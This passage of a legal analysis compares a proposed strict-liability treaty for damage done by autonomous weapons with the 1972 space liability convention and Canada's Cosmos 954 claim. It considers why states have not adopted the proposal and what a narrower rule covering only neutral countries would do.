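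Canada did not have to find out which component had failed or who in the Soviet programme was to blame. If a similar treaty covered autonomous weapons, State B could skip most of the argument about the aircraft's settings and what its officers should have foreseen. State B would still have to prove whose aircraft it was and what damage it did. It also could not be certain of payment. The space convention provides for a claims commission if negotiations fail, but the commission's award binds the parties only if they have agreed to be bound. Canada settled for half of its claim even though the rule was in its favour.

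Governments have not adopted Crootof's proposal, and the comparison with space suggests several reasons. Satellites rarely hit anything, and any country may be the victim, so in 1972 the launching states accepted a small risk in return for being protected themselves. Armies expect to cause damage in war, and the states with the most autonomous weapons would expect to pay far more than they received. Satellites are also fairly easy to trace, whereas an army may want to conceal what it used and where.

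A rule for autonomous weapons alone would also produce odd results. The family of someone killed by a misdirected shell might get nothing, while a family next door could claim for a death caused by a munition that selected its own target. An army might then prefer the shell even if it was more dangerous to civilians. Crootof's 2022 version avoids this by covering every weapon, but states would then have to pay for attacks that IHL permits, which is a much larger concession. Governments may also prefer voluntary payments, which leave them free to deny any legal duty.

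A treaty covering only damage in countries outside the conflict would be closer to the space convention. Such countries gain nothing from the war and, like Canada in 1978, have done nothing to cause the damage. If State B was at peace with State A, it could claim for the ambulance under such a treaty whatever the software had mistaken it for, and State A's officers would have good reason to keep their search areas well away from the border.
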